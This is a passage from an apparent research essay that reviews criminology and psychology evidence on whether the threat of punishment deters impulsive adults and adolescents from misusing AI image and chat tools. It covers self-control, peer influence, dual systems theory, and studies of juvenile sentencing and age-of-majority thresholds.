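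Perceived risk had the largest effect on people with the least self-control. Among those with very low self-control in adolescence, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived risk was associated with 0.87 fewer kinds of crime. Among those with very high self-control, the figure was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The pattern was similar when people were grouped by how criminal they considered themselves. In the quarter who considered themselves most criminal, those who saw the least risk reported 7.5 kinds of crime on average, and those who saw the most reported 3.9. In the quarter who considered themselves least criminal, the averages were 1.2 and 1.1.

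Differences in study design explain much of the conflict between these findings. University students have usually shown some ability to work for distant rewards, so student samples contain few very impulsive people. Students also report what they would do in hypothetical situations, and some may boast that no penalty would stop them. The Dunedin study covered a whole birth cohort and collected its members' reports of actual crimes.

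This study also has a weakness. People who often get away with crime may learn that the risk is low, so low perceived risk could be a result of offending as well as a cause. Measuring perceived risk years before the crimes reduces this problem but does not remove it, because many of those who offended at 26 had also offended as teenagers.

An impulsive person may ignore the threat of punishment on a particular evening and still respond to it over several years, by avoiding certain friends or giving up a habit. Wright and colleagues review interviews in which more than half of 113 Californian robbers said they had done no planning before their last crime, and about two-thirds of a group of burglars in St Louis avoided thinking about capture. Yet fear of returning to prison was a main reason persistent thieves gave up crime.

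The argument's second premise, that impulsive and young users often do not weigh consequences, is therefore too strong if it means that threats do not work on impulsive people. Threats may work better on them than on anyone else. But among the Dunedin participants, the most crime-prone who saw the highest risk still committed more than three times as many kinds of crime as the least crime-prone who saw the lowest risk. Deterrence can greatly reduce this group's offending and still leave most of the problem.

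### Impulsivity in adults and in particular moments

Impulsivity is not confined to the young. The former prisoners in the Italian study, who discounted the future steeply, had an average age of 38. *Individual differences in decision-making* uses the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing to test whether economic hardship makes people over 50 more impulsive.

A usually patient person can also become impulsive for a short time. In one experiment, adults who watched a film clip about a death became more impulsive than those who watched a neutral one. *Childhood socioeconomic deprivation, but not current mood, is associated with behavioural disinhibition*, a later paper that cites this experiment, found no such link with current mood. Leontyev and Yamauchi (2025), in *Core components of emotional impulsivity*, accept that emotions strongly influence impulsive choices and actions, but describe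 the evidence on how this works as inconsistent.

Drinking can make people temporarily impulsive, which the student surveys don't capture because the students were presumably sober when they answered. Real drink-drivers decide after drinking, when they may forget a penalty they would weigh sensibly on a questionnaire. Haste can have a similar effect, since someone who acts within seconds has little time to remember a penalty.

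The 30-year-old would probably score well on a self-control test on an ordinary day, so screening for habitually impulsive users would not identify her beforehand. Any protection that covers her has to apply to ordinary adults too.

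## How adolescents make risky decisions

Many psychologists think that adolescents are more prone than adults to rash choices, mainly when they are emotional, excited or watched by friends. They call decisions made in these conditions "hot" and distinguish them from "cold" ones, which people make calmly with time to think. If they are right, a 15-year-old in a classroom could fully understand the penalty for making a fake nude, then ignore it that afternoon among friends.

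### Dual systems theory

*An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency* calls dual systems theory the dominant paradigm for understanding adolescent risk-taking. In *A Social Neuroscience Perspective on Adolescent Risk-Taking*, Steinberg (2008) set out to explain why risk-taking rises between childhood and adolescence and then declines in adulthood. According to the theory, changes around puberty make rewards more attractive, and this sensitivity peaks in mid-adolescence. Self-control develops gradually and is not complete until the twenties, so teenagers are strongly attracted to rewards while they are still learning to resist them.

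*The value of the dual systems model of adolescent risk-taking* (Strang, Chein and Steinberg, 2013) places the theory's reward system mainly in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. It places the control system mainly in the lateral prefrontal, parietal and anterior cingulate cortices.

The theory makes two predictions that matter for user accountability. The ability to reason calmly should reach adult levels years before self-control does, and this gap should be most apparent when a decision is emotionally charged.

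### The maturity gap

Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) reported the largest test of the first prediction in *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*. They compared the cognitive capacity and psychosocial maturity of 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, including Sweden, the United States, Kenya and the Philippines.

| | Cognitive capacity | Psychosocial maturity |
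|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Working memory, recalling digits in reverse order, producing words quickly | Resistance to peers, willingness to wait for larger rewards, learning to avoid losing decks of cards, pausing before the first move in a puzzle |
| Overall pattern | Rose steeply until about 16, then changed little | Rose steadily from 10 to 30 |
| Main exceptions | Jordan | No significant age pattern in Jordan or Kenya; a decline after the mid-20s in Colombia |

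The researchers call the difference a maturity gap. They therefore propose a legal age boundary of perhaps 16 for decisions that people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion, and another of 18 or older for decisions where these may compromise judgement.

The finding that reasoning plateaus is solid, since it held in ten of the 11 countries. The finding about psychosocial maturity is weaker. Age accounted for only 9% of the variation in it, so many 15-year-olds must have more self-control than many 25-year-olds. The overall trend was also a straight line, so it doesn't show an age at which people become mature. The United States was the only country where the curve levelled off in the twenties, as the theory predicts. The researchers had expected psychosocial maturity to vary between countries, because cultures differ in how much self-restraint they demand of the young.

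The study also compared people of different ages at one time, so it could not show how any individual changed. Staff tested each participant individually in a two-hour session at home, at school or somewhere else the participant chose. The setting was therefore calm, even when the abilities being measured matter in emotionally charged situations. Testing the second prediction requires an experiment that tests teenagers in front of their friends.

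### What happens when friends are watching

In *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making*, Gardner and Steinberg (2005) randomly assigned 306 people to complete a set of tests either alone or with two others of their own age. In one test, a driving game, players earned points by moving a car as far as they could after a traffic light turned yellow, and lost the points if it crashed.

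People in groups took more risks than people on their own, and thought more about the benefits of risky behaviour than about its drawbacks. Being in a group had a stronger effect on those aged 13–16 and 18–22 than on adults of 24 and over. In a driving game, risk scores were about twice as high in a group as alone for the youngest players, about 50% higher for those aged 18–22, and no different for the oldest. An AI policy that protects only minors would leave out those aged 18–22, who are legally adults.

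In *Peers Increase Adolescent Risk Taking* (2011), Chein, Albert, Steinberg and colleagues then looked for the effect in the brain. Forty people played a similar driving game in a scanner. At each of 20 junctions, they could brake and lose a little time, or drive on and risk a crash that would lose them more. Each player brought two friends, who watched half the rounds from the next room. The researchers asked the friends not to push the player towards either choice.

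The 14 teenagers drove much as the older players did when they were alone. Only the teenagers took significantly more risks when friends were watching. They also showed more activity then in the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, two regions involved in predicting and valuing rewards. Teenagers had less activity in control regions than adults did, but this activity did not change when friends were watching.

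If this is right, friends make the risky choice more rewarding without changing self-control. In Becker's model, that means a larger gain, *Y*. A patient person who expects a gain of 4 from an offence and a penalty worth 6 will refrain. If his friends' laughter raises the gain to 7, he will go ahead, even though he remembers the penalty and gives it full weight. A large enough increase in the threat would still stop him.

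The scanner study is too small to establish this. The effect of friends on choices did not differ significantly between age groups (*p* = 0.084). The increase in teenagers' risky choices was significant on a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. On the more usual two-tailed test, it would have been right at the conventional cut-off of 0.05. The increase in crashes was much clearer.

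### Later studies of the peer effect

Later experiments have found a smaller and less consistent effect. Lorenz and Kray (2022) even found that being observed by a peer reduced risk-taking. *Effects of peer observation on risky decision-making in adolescence* (2022), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 53 research reports covering more than 5,000 participants. On average, observation raised risk-taking by 0.16 standard deviations. If risk-taking follows a bell curve, there is about a 55% chance that a teenager watched by peers would take more risks than one who is alone, compared with 50% if observation had no effect.

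That average combines effects that differ greatly by type of audience. The effect was statistically significant only when the watching peers also showed that they favoured risk. Reynolds, in *Analogue Study of Peer Influence on Risk-Taking Behavior in Older Adolescents*, likewise found in a single experiment that peers increased risk-taking when they encouraged it, but not when they were merely present.

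*A meta-analysis of susceptibility to peer influence effects in adolescence* (University of Delaware, 2025) was broader and found a larger average effect of 0.47 standard deviations across 79 reports. It covered helpful and antisocial behaviour as well as risk-taking, and other kinds of influence besides watching, so the two averages do not conflict. Adolescents were more likely to copy what they had seen peers do than to change their behaviour because peers were present or gave them feedback.

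Teenagers therefore seem to take more risks when their friends encourage them or do the same thing first. The evidence supports this better than the original claim that an audience is enough to make them reckless, which looks too strong. The invented 15-year-old still fits the pattern, because his friends are laughing as he types. A silent friend across the room would probably make little difference.

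### Whether risk-taking peaks in adolescence

Dual systems theory implies that adolescents should take more risks than both children and adults. Defoe and three colleagues tested this in a 2015 meta-analysis of studies using laboratory tasks, reprinted in *The Puzzle of Adolescent Risk Taking* (Defoe, 2016). They counted a choice as risky if its possible outcomes varied more widely than those of the alternative. By this definition, an even chance of $4 or nothing is riskier than a certain $2, although both are worth $2 on average.

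| Comparison | Average difference, in standard deviations | How often a random member of the first group takes more risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adolescents and adults | 0.37 | 60% |
| Early adolescents and older adolescents | 0.15 | 54% |
| Early adolescents and children | 0.04 | 51% |
| Adolescents and children | 0.00 | 50% |

The percentages are based on bell curves of equal width. The groups overlap enough that a randomly chosen adult would be a greater risk-taker than a randomly chosen adolescent four times in ten.

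The pooled studies show that children take as many risks as adolescents, which is the harder result to explain for the theory that risk-taking peaks in adolescence. When a task offered a safe option, adolescents took fewer risks than children. Some individual experiments do find the predicted peak. *Adolescents’ heightened risk-seeking in a probabilistic gambling task* found that risky choices were most common at 14.4 years.

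The theory's predictions were more accurate for hot tasks. Adolescents took more risks than adults on hot tasks that gave immediate feedback on gains and losses. One card game in the meta-analysis has hot and cold versions. In the hot version, players turn over cards one at a time, see each result immediately and decide whether to continue. In the cold version, they choose the number of cards in advance and learn the results only after all the rounds are over.

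Defoe and her colleagues suggest that children take fewer risks than teenagers in real life because they have less "risk opportunity", or fewer chances to take risks. Parents watch them more closely, and they can't drive or easily buy alcohol. But many children have already used generative AI by the age of 9. If children are as willing as teenagers to take a risk when they get the chance, giving them the same tools removes one of the main limits on their risk-taking.

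### Different kinds of risk-taking

Romer, Reyna and Satterthwaite (2017) accept that adolescence is a risky period but dispute dual systems theory's explanation for it. In *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking*, they argue that researchers have combined three kinds of risk-taking that change differently with age.

**Acting without thinking** best fits the popular image of teenagers. It peaks in early adolescence, but mainly in a minority who already had poor self-control as children and often still have it as adults. In a group of young people in Philadelphia, those whose drug use escalated at 13 to 15 were much more likely to be highly impulsive than sensation seekers. Other sensation seekers also tried drugs but typically did not go on to use them regularly.

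From childhood on, people become steadily less likely to take risks when they know the odds or to choose a small reward now over a larger one later.

**Taking risks with unknown odds** seems to peak in adolescence. Adults will give up a good deal of expected reward to avoid such risks, while adolescents are more willing to try the uncertain option and find out what happens. Romer and colleagues regard this as useful because it is how young people learn about the world.

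Romer and colleagues also point to the timing of harm. If an imbalance in the brain caused it, harm should peak in mid-adolescence, when the imbalance is greatest. In the United States, however, gonorrhoea and chlamydia are most common at 20 to 24, and the share of driving deaths due to alcohol is highest between 21 and 34. Romer and colleagues attribute these later peaks to inexperience and the new opportunities that come with age. This argument is weaker than it looks, because willingness to take risks could peak earlier but cause less harm for lack of opportunity, as when a 15-year-old is willing to drive drunk but has no car.

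Survey evidence suggests that teenagers can be reasoned with about risk. American surveys have asked students about drugs every year since 1975. In years when more students thought a drug was risky, fewer used it. The correlation between perceived risk and use was −0.83 for alcohol, −0.80 for cigarettes and −0.63 for marijuana. Yearly averages can't prove that beliefs caused the change, since falling use might make a drug seem stranger and more dangerous, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that teenagers ignore consequences. The perceived risk in these surveys was harm from the drug rather than punishment.

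If, as surveys suggest, only 1–2% of American teenagers have made a fake nude of someone else, we may learn little about who does it from the average teenager's self-control. Those few could be the impulsive minority whom Romer and colleagues describe, or fairly ordinary teenagers whose friends encouraged them. Nobody has measured the impulsivity of the people who make these images, so we can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right.

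### The evidence for two brain systems

Even if teenagers behave as dual systems theory predicts, the cause may not be the uneven brain development it proposes. Romer and colleagues describe a study that scanned 33 people in childhood, adolescence and young adulthood. The researchers measured how far each person's emotional and reward regions had developed ahead of the prefrontal cortex, and found no correlation with the risks that person reported taking as an adolescent. With only 33 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Extra activity in the ventral striatum is not clear evidence of recklessness either, because it occurs when adolescents are learning from rewards.

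*On Imbalance of Impulse Control and Sensation Seeking and Adolescent Risk* also tested dual systems theory, using questionnaires to track both traits in the same people as they grew up. The theory predicts that sensation seeking is stronger in mid-adolescence and that impulse control overtakes it later. The paper identified three typical paths, and none matched this full pattern. In one path, however, impulse control became stronger than sensation seeking from late adolescence, as the theory predicts.

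França, Segura and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research on puberty, which Steinberg's account treats as the start of the process behind adolescent risk-taking, in *The Effect of Pubertal Status on Self‐Regulation of Behavior and Executive Functions*. They found 125 studies, but only 28 had separated the effect of puberty from the effect of age, and their results were mixed. The reviewers call the evidence inconclusive for both hot (emotionally charged) and cold (emotionally neutral) self-control.

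*Socioemotional and Executive Control Mismatch in Adolescence and Risks for Initiating Drinking* (Zhao, Milecki and colleagues, 2025) gives the theory more support. The study used up to nine years of scans and tests from 633 young Americans who drank little or nothing at the start, 238 of whom later began drinking heavily. Before they did, these 238 had higher scores on two of three combined measures of brain connectivity and emotional or social behaviour. They did not differ from the others on the four measures of executive control until after they began drinking heavily. This supports the idea that the emotional system develops early in people who go on to take risks. But the two measures on which they scored higher mostly reflected anxiety, low mood, responses to stress and having deviant friends, which are quite different from a heightened taste for rewards.

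For preventing misuse, how teenagers behave matters more than why. If they misuse image tools more when friends are cheering them on, keeping the tools out of those situations should help, whether the cause lies in the ventral striatum, a brain region involved in reward, or in inexperience.

### Hot and cold decisions at the prompt box

The experiments above used gambles, card games and simulated driving. None involved generative AI, and players usually risked points, money or time without harming anyone else. Applying their findings to AI misuse is therefore an extrapolation, though they suggest different predictions for different cases.

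| Misuse | Conditions | What the research suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A fake nude made while friends laugh | Hot: quick, social and encouraged | Teenagers go ahead more readily than they would alone, and more readily than adults |
| Abusive messages fabricated after a quarrel | Hot, but solitary | The peer experiments do not apply, and adults are at risk too |
| A fake nude made alone out of curiosity | Fairly cold, with unknown odds of trouble | Teenagers are somewhat more willing than adults to find out what happens |
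| A fraud planned over several weeks | Cold: slow and solitary | Age makes little difference from about 16 |

A teenager alone with a phone may still have an audience in a group chat. *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts* describes an experiment on this kind of remote observation, in which adolescents took more risks than adults when peers were observing them, but not in private. Encouragement to take risks affected both age groups. An adult whose friends are asking for the next image may therefore be more like the 15-year-old than the theory implies, as the case of the Australian who made fake images for bachelor parties suggests.

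*Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* notes that adolescents generally commit antisocial acts in groups, while adults commit them alone. If AI misuse follows this pattern, much of what teenagers do with image tools will involve emotionally charged ("hot") decisions. But it may not, since making an image takes one person and one device, whereas vandalism or a fight usually happens where friends are already together.

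Speed may make image tools more tempting than the laboratory games. In the hot card game, players see their losses as quickly as their gains, so a bad result can teach them to stop. Someone who makes a fake nude gets the picture within seconds, while any punishment comes days or weeks later, if at all. Each successful image is then a reward with no visible penalty, which gives the user a reason to make another.

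Unclear penalties, like those in the chatbot terms that Pandit and colleagues read, are likely to work especially badly on teenagers. An adult who dislikes unknown odds may stay well within the rules, but a teenager is more likely to test them. A school or company that states specific consequences turns an unknown risk into a known one, and adolescents respond to known risks more as adults do. Specific penalties would help only if the user thinks about them and they are likely enough to be worth avoiding.

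Making an image and sharing it are separate decisions, and an adolescent may be calm for one and excited for the other. The curious student who makes a fake nude alone at night has time to delete it. If he shows it to friends the next day and they want copies, he decides in the heat of the moment whether to share it, and sharing does most of the damage. Conversely, a boy who makes an image on a dare may decide not to send it once his friends have gone home. A warning before sharing might therefore reach some people who ignored one when they made the image, although no experiment described here tested that.

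This research offers the least excuse for the 17-year-old fraudster. His reasoning is close to an adult's, he works alone, and he has weeks to reconsider his plan. He may still be more impatient than he will be at 25, but the peer experiments don't suggest that he fails to understand what he is doing. If he goes ahead, he may simply have concluded that he is unlikely to be caught.

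## Whether the threat of punishment deters young people

The fear of being caught deters some young people, including some with serious criminal records. Harsher penalties seem to have much less additional effect, although there is contrary evidence from a few well-known studies. The research covers ordinary crimes such as theft and assault, so applying it to AI misuse requires some extrapolation.

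### Serious young offenders

The most detailed evidence comes from Pathways to Desistance, a study that followed 1,354 young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years. Nearly all were 14 to 17 at the time of the court case that brought them into the study, and most had committed felonies, the more serious class of crime in American law. Researchers interviewed them every six months for three years and then once a year, reaching about 90% of them each time. They also collected arrest records, so the results do not depend only on what the offenders admitted.

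Courts sent some of these teenagers to institutions and put others on probation. Loughran and colleagues report that those sent to institutions went on to average 1.2 new arrests a year, against 0.63 for those on probation. They also admitted more offences, 10.9 a year against 8.3. But the two groups were different from the start, because courts tend to send the riskiest offenders to institutions. When the researchers matched offenders with similar backgrounds, the difference nearly disappeared. The small harmful effect of institutions that remained could have been due to chance.

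Longer stays did not reduce reoffending further. Teenagers held in an institution for more than 13 months were about as likely to reoffend as similar teenagers held for less time. Self-reported offending was lower after stays of six to ten months than after stays of under six months, but the researchers gave this difference little weight because some of the groups were very small.

These results show that the harsher of two punishments worked no better on average. They do not show that punishing serious offenders achieves nothing, because probation is a punishment too. By analogy, a permanent ban from an AI service may be no better than a month's ban at deterring a user from offending elsewhere, although it keeps them off that service for longer.

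### What an arrest teaches

An arrest deters someone from reoffending only if it makes them think they are more likely to be caught and that belief changes their behavior. The Pathways researchers tested the first condition by comparing what offenders believed before and after an arrest.

On average, an arrest raised a person's estimate of the risk of being caught by about 5% divided by the number of crimes he had committed. Someone arrested for one of five thefts would therefore raise his estimate by only about 1%. This is roughly how a sensible person would learn from experience, since the four thefts he got away with are also evidence. Offenders whose crimes went undetected lowered their estimates.

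Experienced offenders learned less from being arrested, probably because they already had a firm idea of their chances of being caught. What offenders learned was also specific to the type of crime, so an arrest for stealing did little to make assault seem riskier. If AI misuse follows the same pattern, a student should learn more from being caught after his first fake nude than after his twentieth, but he may learn nothing about the risk of using a chatbot for fraud.

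### The 30% threshold

Deterrence also requires that people who think they are more likely to be caught commit fewer crimes. In the Pathways data they did, but only when they thought their chance of being caught was above a certain level.

| Perceived chance of being caught | What happened to offending as it rose |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | No measurable change |
| 30% to 90% | Fell steadily |
| Above 90% | Fell faster |

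Loughran and colleagues think that offenders dismiss a threat until it seems credible, and that they treat a very high risk as a certainty. Becker's model has no such threshold. In the earlier illustration, the 17-year-old gave up his fraud when he came to believe that his chance of being caught had risen from 2% to 6%. The Pathways results suggest that a change of that size would make no difference to him.

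The 30% figure is perceived risk, so a student who wrongly thinks that schools trace half of all fake nudes is well above the threshold. The exact figure deserves some caution, because the most frequent offenders in the study saw the least risk and the greatest rewards. Part of the flat stretch below 30% may therefore reflect who gave those low estimates. An ordinary teenager who put the risk at 20% might still find it frightening.

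Uncertainty about the chance of being caught could add some deterrence. Among people who thought the risk of being caught for a money-making crime was low, perceived risk had a stronger deterrent effect on those who were less sure of their estimate. This fits an older proposal that police should patrol unpredictably because most people prefer known risks to unknown ones.

Laboratory studies suggest the opposite, because they found adolescents unusually willing to try options with unknown odds. Age may explain some of the conflict, since the Pathways participants averaged 16 at the start and were adults by the end. The type of offence may explain more. A company's random account reviews might worry the 17-year-old, who has weeks to wonder whether anyone is reading his messages, but they seem less likely to have much effect on the 15-year-old. In either case the company can make the penalty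 clear, because only the chance of detection needs to be unpredictable.

### Crossing into adulthood

Most American states send people who offend before their 18th birthday to juvenile court and those who offend after it to adult court, where sentences are much longer. Little else about a person changes on that birthday, so if harsher penalties deter young people, crime should drop suddenly at 18.

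In *Juvenile Crime and Punishment*, Levitt (1997) compared American states between 1978 and 1993, when juvenile courts became lenient relative to adult courts and violent crime rose much faster among juveniles than adults. He concluded that the change in relative punishment could account for 60% of the difference in growth. Crime also changed at the age of majority as deterrence predicts. As young people reached adulthood, violent crime fell by nearly 4% in states where juvenile courts were most lenient compared with adult courts, but rose by 23% in states that were relatively harsh on juveniles, according to NBER's summary of his paper, *Juvenile Crime Rates are Related to Punishment* (1998).

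Economists express such results as an elasticity, the percentage change in crime divided by the percentage change in punishment. Levitt's estimates imply that juvenile violent crime would have grown by 74% rather than 107% if punishment per crime had risen by 60% for juveniles, as it did for adults, instead of falling by 20%. That is 33 percentage points less growth in crime for 80 points more punishment, or an elasticity of about −0.4.

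*The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (Lee and McCrary, 2009), a later study of Florida, found almost no effect. The researchers used the exact birth dates of 64,073 people whom police had arrested at least once before they turned 17. For each week after the 17th birthday, they calculated the share of people not yet arrested since turning 17 who were arrested that week. They then checked whether this rate changed abruptly at 18.

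Penalties certainly jumped. The chance that an arrest led to formal prosecution as an adult rose from about 20% just before the 18th birthday to between 60% and 70% just after it, and the expected sentence more than tripled. But the odds of being arrested fell by only 1.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The data ruled out a fall of 11% or more. Since the expected sentence was 230% longer, even that fall would imply an elasticity of only

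−11% ÷ 230% ≈ −0.05

Using a fuller model that allows for offenders who plan ahead, Lee and McCrary estimate that making sentences 10% longer would reduce crime by at most 1.3% (an elasticity of −0.13). They suggest that young offenders have such short time horizons that they see little difference between a long sentence and a short one.

Another explanation is that teenagers underestimate how much the risk of jail increases at the age of majority. Hjalmarsson (2008), in *Crime and Expected Punishment*, found that young Americans thought their chance of going to jail was 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached that age, but the real increase appeared to be substantially larger.

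British evidence gives more support to deterrence. In *Deterrence and age thresholds in punishment in British criminal law*, Braakmann (2013) analysed four annual surveys of about 2,500 young people in England and Wales. He estimated that they became 8–10% less likely to offend at 18, when they became subject to adult courts. He found no change at 15, when courts gained wider powers to lock them up.

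Only 5% of these people had ever been arrested, so the results apply more closely to ordinary students. Leaving out everyone who had been arrested, taken to court or imprisoned made little difference. The main weakness is that the surveys recorded age in whole years. Many people leave school, start work or move out in the year they turn 18, and any of these could change how often they offend. Controlling for such changes barely altered the estimates, but measuring age to the day, as in Florida, better separates the effect of turning 18 from them.

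### Changing the age limit

A study that looks for a sudden drop in crime at 18 could miss deterrence that begins earlier. A 16-year-old who knows that adult courts are harsh may decide that staying in a gang has no future, and leave well before he turns 18. Crime would then decline gradually over several years, with little further drop at 18.

Arora (2018), in *Juvenile Crime and Anticipated Punishment*, tested this idea with data from four north-eastern states, including Connecticut and Massachusetts. She models criminal experience as an investment that makes later crimes more profitable. Raising the age of majority from 17 to 18 gives young people another year to use that experience at low risk. The model therefore predicts more crime among younger teenagers as well as 17-year-olds.

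Arrests of 13- to 16-year-olds rose after these changes. Across the age groups under 18, arrests for several offences associated with street gangs, including robbery, burglary and drug crimes, rose by more than 15%. Arrests for drink-driving and breaking alcohol laws did not rise, which is consistent with the investment explanation, because practice at drink-driving doesn't prepare anyone for a criminal career. The published version, Arora (2023), also finds that the increase came mainly from younger teenagers and was considerably larger than studies of the birthday itself would suggest.

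She estimated the social cost at about $65,000 for each 17-year-old the change spared from adult punishment, but thought the benefits of avoiding a criminal record might well be worth that much.

In July 2010 Denmark lowered the age of criminal responsibility from 15 to 14, then reversed the decision 20 months later. In *Lowering the Minimum Age of Criminal Responsibility*, Damm, Larsen and colleagues (2025) examined records of 162,959 young people and found no sign that the reform reduced crime among 14-year-olds. Reported crime rose, most clearly among those who had offended before.

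Ignorance of the law is unlikely to explain this result. In an earlier version of the study, Damm and colleagues counted more than 300 mentions of the age limit in national newspapers in the year before the reform. Schools also taught the subject in social studies.

A better explanation is that the new penalties were mild. The most common offence was shoplifting, and 71% of convictions of 14-year-olds in 2011 led to a fine. Before the reform, social services could place a child in care in the most serious cases, so some 14-year-olds may have seen a fine as no worse than a social worker's involvement. The reform is therefore a good test of whether prosecution and a criminal record deter young people from petty crime, but a weaker test of whether a frightening penalty would.

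Prosecution may also have done harm. Among 14-year-old offenders whose cases went through the legal system, reoffending within 18 months rose by 10%, according to Schrøder (2017), a report from Aarhus University. In the earlier version of the study, they were also less likely to be in an ordinary ninth-grade class and got lower grades in their final exams. The researchers suggest that being labelled a criminal may have made them more likely to behave like one. This is an argument for schools to respond to fake nudes with consequences that protect the victim without pushing the offender out of education.

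### Trying teenagers as adults

Every American state allows adult courts to try some juveniles. Supporters hope that the prospect of an adult sentence will deter the most serious crimes.

In 1978, New York passed a law that sent people as young as 13 or 14 to adult court for certain offences. In their review of earlier research, Damm and colleagues describe a study that found no effect on killings, assaults, rapes or arson by juveniles, although the law might have prevented an increase in robberies. Redding (2010), in *Juvenile Transfer Laws*, concluded from the wider research that transfer laws, which send juveniles to adult court, probably have little deterrent effect. Youth Today's *Juvenile Transfer Laws* (2008), a short article on his work, reports that few violent young offenders had known that an adult court could try them, and none had expected it.

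The effect of transfer to adult court on the young people transferred is less clear. The Task Force on Community Preventive Services (2007), an independent American panel, recommended against using transfer to reduce violence, because transferred teenagers typically became more violent than those who stayed in the juvenile system. It found too little evidence to judge the effect on other young people. OJJDP's *Transfer of Juveniles to Adult Court* (2012), a bulletin from the Pathways study, suggests that transfer can increase or reduce offending, depending on the person's offence and record.

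*Estimating the Impact of the Age of Criminal Majority* (Mueller-Smith, Pyle and Walker, 2023) compared first-time felony defendants in Detroit who were just under or just over 17, then the age of criminal majority in Michigan. This avoided much of the problem of comparing different kinds of offender. Defendants prosecuted as adults faced 20% fewer felony cases over the next five years, but also earned 21% less.

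Incapacitation explains much of that reduction. Adult convictions seemed to increase later offending, perhaps because an adult record is harder to seal. But defendants whose cases were dismissed in adult court also reoffended less than those whose cases were dismissed in juvenile court. The frightening experience of adult court may have deterred them even though they weren't punished. If so, a serious meeting with the police or a head teacher might have some of the same effect without leaving a lasting record.

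### The best case for deterring the young

Supporters of user accountability can fairly reply that most of these disappointing results concern the severity of punishment. Longer stays in institutions, adult courts, transfer laws and the Danish reform all made punishment heavier or more formal, but none was designed to make capture more likely. Pathways participants, who were teenagers with serious convictions and many of whom had been in trouble several times, offended less when they thought capture was more likely and put the chance above 30%. If the prospect of arrest can restrain them, it should also be able to restrain a 15-year-old with a phone.

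Levitt's results may support the same conclusion. He measured how harshly a state punished juveniles partly by how many it held in custody for each crime. Arora points out that this number also rises when police catch more offenders. Some of the apparent effect of harsher punishment could therefore come from a higher chance of being caught, which would strengthen the case for better detection over long sentences.

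Ordinary students also have more to lose. Criminologists call the ties that punishment puts at risk, such as a job or a marriage, a stake in conformity. Loughran and colleagues cite research on men arrested for domestic violence in Milwaukee, which found that arrest reduced later violence among those who were married and employed but increased it among those who were neither. A student's stake includes a place at school, university applications, friends and the trust of parents. A student with a clean record might dread a two-week suspension that might mean little to someone who has already been in an institution.

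This is a strong case, but a stricter policy can deter only the few students who are tempted, and they may value school less than their classmates do or be too excited to think about it. The Milwaukee offenders were also adults who had already been arrested, so their behavior doesn't show whether the prospect of punishment alone affects teenagers in the same way.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Who was studied | Change in punishment | What happened to crime |
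|---|---|---|---|
| Levitt | Whole age groups in American states | Juvenile courts became more lenient relative to adult ones | Juvenile violence grew faster |
| Lee and McCrary | Floridians arrested before 17 | Adult courts from 18 | Little or no change |
| Braakmann | General population, England and Wales | Adult courts from 18 | Fell by 8–10% |
| Arora | Teenagers in American states | Adult courts a year later | Rose, mainly at younger ages |
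| Damm and colleagues | Danish teenagers | Prosecution from 14 | No fall |

Part of the gap between Levitt's findings and the Florida study's probably comes from incapacitation, since adult courts keep more offenders locked up. Levitt thought deterrence also played an important role, but the two are hard to separate in annual figures. In Florida, the effect of keeping people in custody was already visible within 30 days of an arrest. Mueller-Smith and colleagues think incapacitation could explain how both studies are right, since in Detroit they found no real sign of deterrence at the age of majority but large falls in later crime when adult courts imprisoned people.

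Some deterrence may not show up in police records. Arora found that reported crime rises sharply at the age when each state starts treating people as adults, even for the most serious offences, which suggests that police are more likely to record an offence by an adult than the same offence by a juvenile. If people commit fewer crimes at 18 but police record a larger share of them, the two changes could cancel out. Lee and McCrary had anticipated this objection and counted only serious crimes, such as robbery and burglary, which they thought officers would not overlook. They also studied people already arrested as juveniles. These precautions help, but Arora's finding leaves some doubt about whether they are enough.

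Neither problem explains Braakmann's results, which are based on self-reported offending and change little when he excludes everyone with a police record. Incapacitation doesn't explain Arora's results either, because 13- to 16-year-olds faced the same sentences before and after the law changed. Some young people probably respond to harsher punishment, even if the immediate effect of turning 18 is small.

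Deterrence seems to depend on the type of crime. Braakmann found a larger drop for property offences (8–9%) than for violent ones (4–6%). The increases Arora found were in offences associated with gangs, and robbery was the one crime that New York's law might have affected. This is a loose pattern from studies with different methods, but it suggests that penalties deter young people mainly from planned crimes for gain. The 17-year-old's fraud fits that description, but a fake nude made for a laugh and the 30-year-old's revenge do not.

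### A student with no record

Most students who might misuse an AI tool have never been arrested, so research on serious offenders may not apply to them. That research could understate how well the threat of punishment deters people, because it leaves out those whom the threat kept from ever offending.

Lee and McCrary argue the reverse. Like Wright and colleagues, they reason that a threat can deter only people who are tempted to offend, so its effect should be easiest to see in those who already have. Previous offenders may also know the law better, since police or courts may have warned them about adult penalties after their first arrest. Braakmann's survey gives this view some support, as offending fell more among people who had offended before.

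Two studies bear more directly on people without a record, but their results differ. In the British survey, the estimates for people with no police contact were similar to the estimates for the whole sample. In Detroit, first-time felony cases did not fall meaningfully when people reached the age at which they would face adult court. Felonies are rarer and more serious than most of the behaviour the British survey covered, so the survey is probably the better guide to a student tempted to break a rule.

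Even so, the British results show no change in offending at 15, when custody became a more realistic possibility. Braakmann suggests that teenagers may see youth institutions as less harsh than prisons, or may be too immature to think through the consequences. His data cannot separate these explanations. A penalty that 15-year-olds fear might still work if the first is right, but not if the second is. The earlier evidence on impulsivity and peers suggests that immaturity is at least part of the explanation.

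School penalties could be more effective than any of the legal changes above because they are quicker, classmates hear about them, and they threaten things students already value. But none of these studies tested school penalties, which also depend on students having a realistic idea of the risk. *Using risk of crime detection to study change in mechanisms of decision-making* (Barnes and colleagues, 2024) cites research in American schools that found only a small association between the actual risk of punishment and the risk children perceived.

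## The chance of being caught for misusing AI, and what warnings add

The threat of punishment works best on people who think they will probably be caught. For most kinds of AI misuse, they probably won't be, because several people have to act before the user is punished, and any one of them may fail to act.

### From request to penalty

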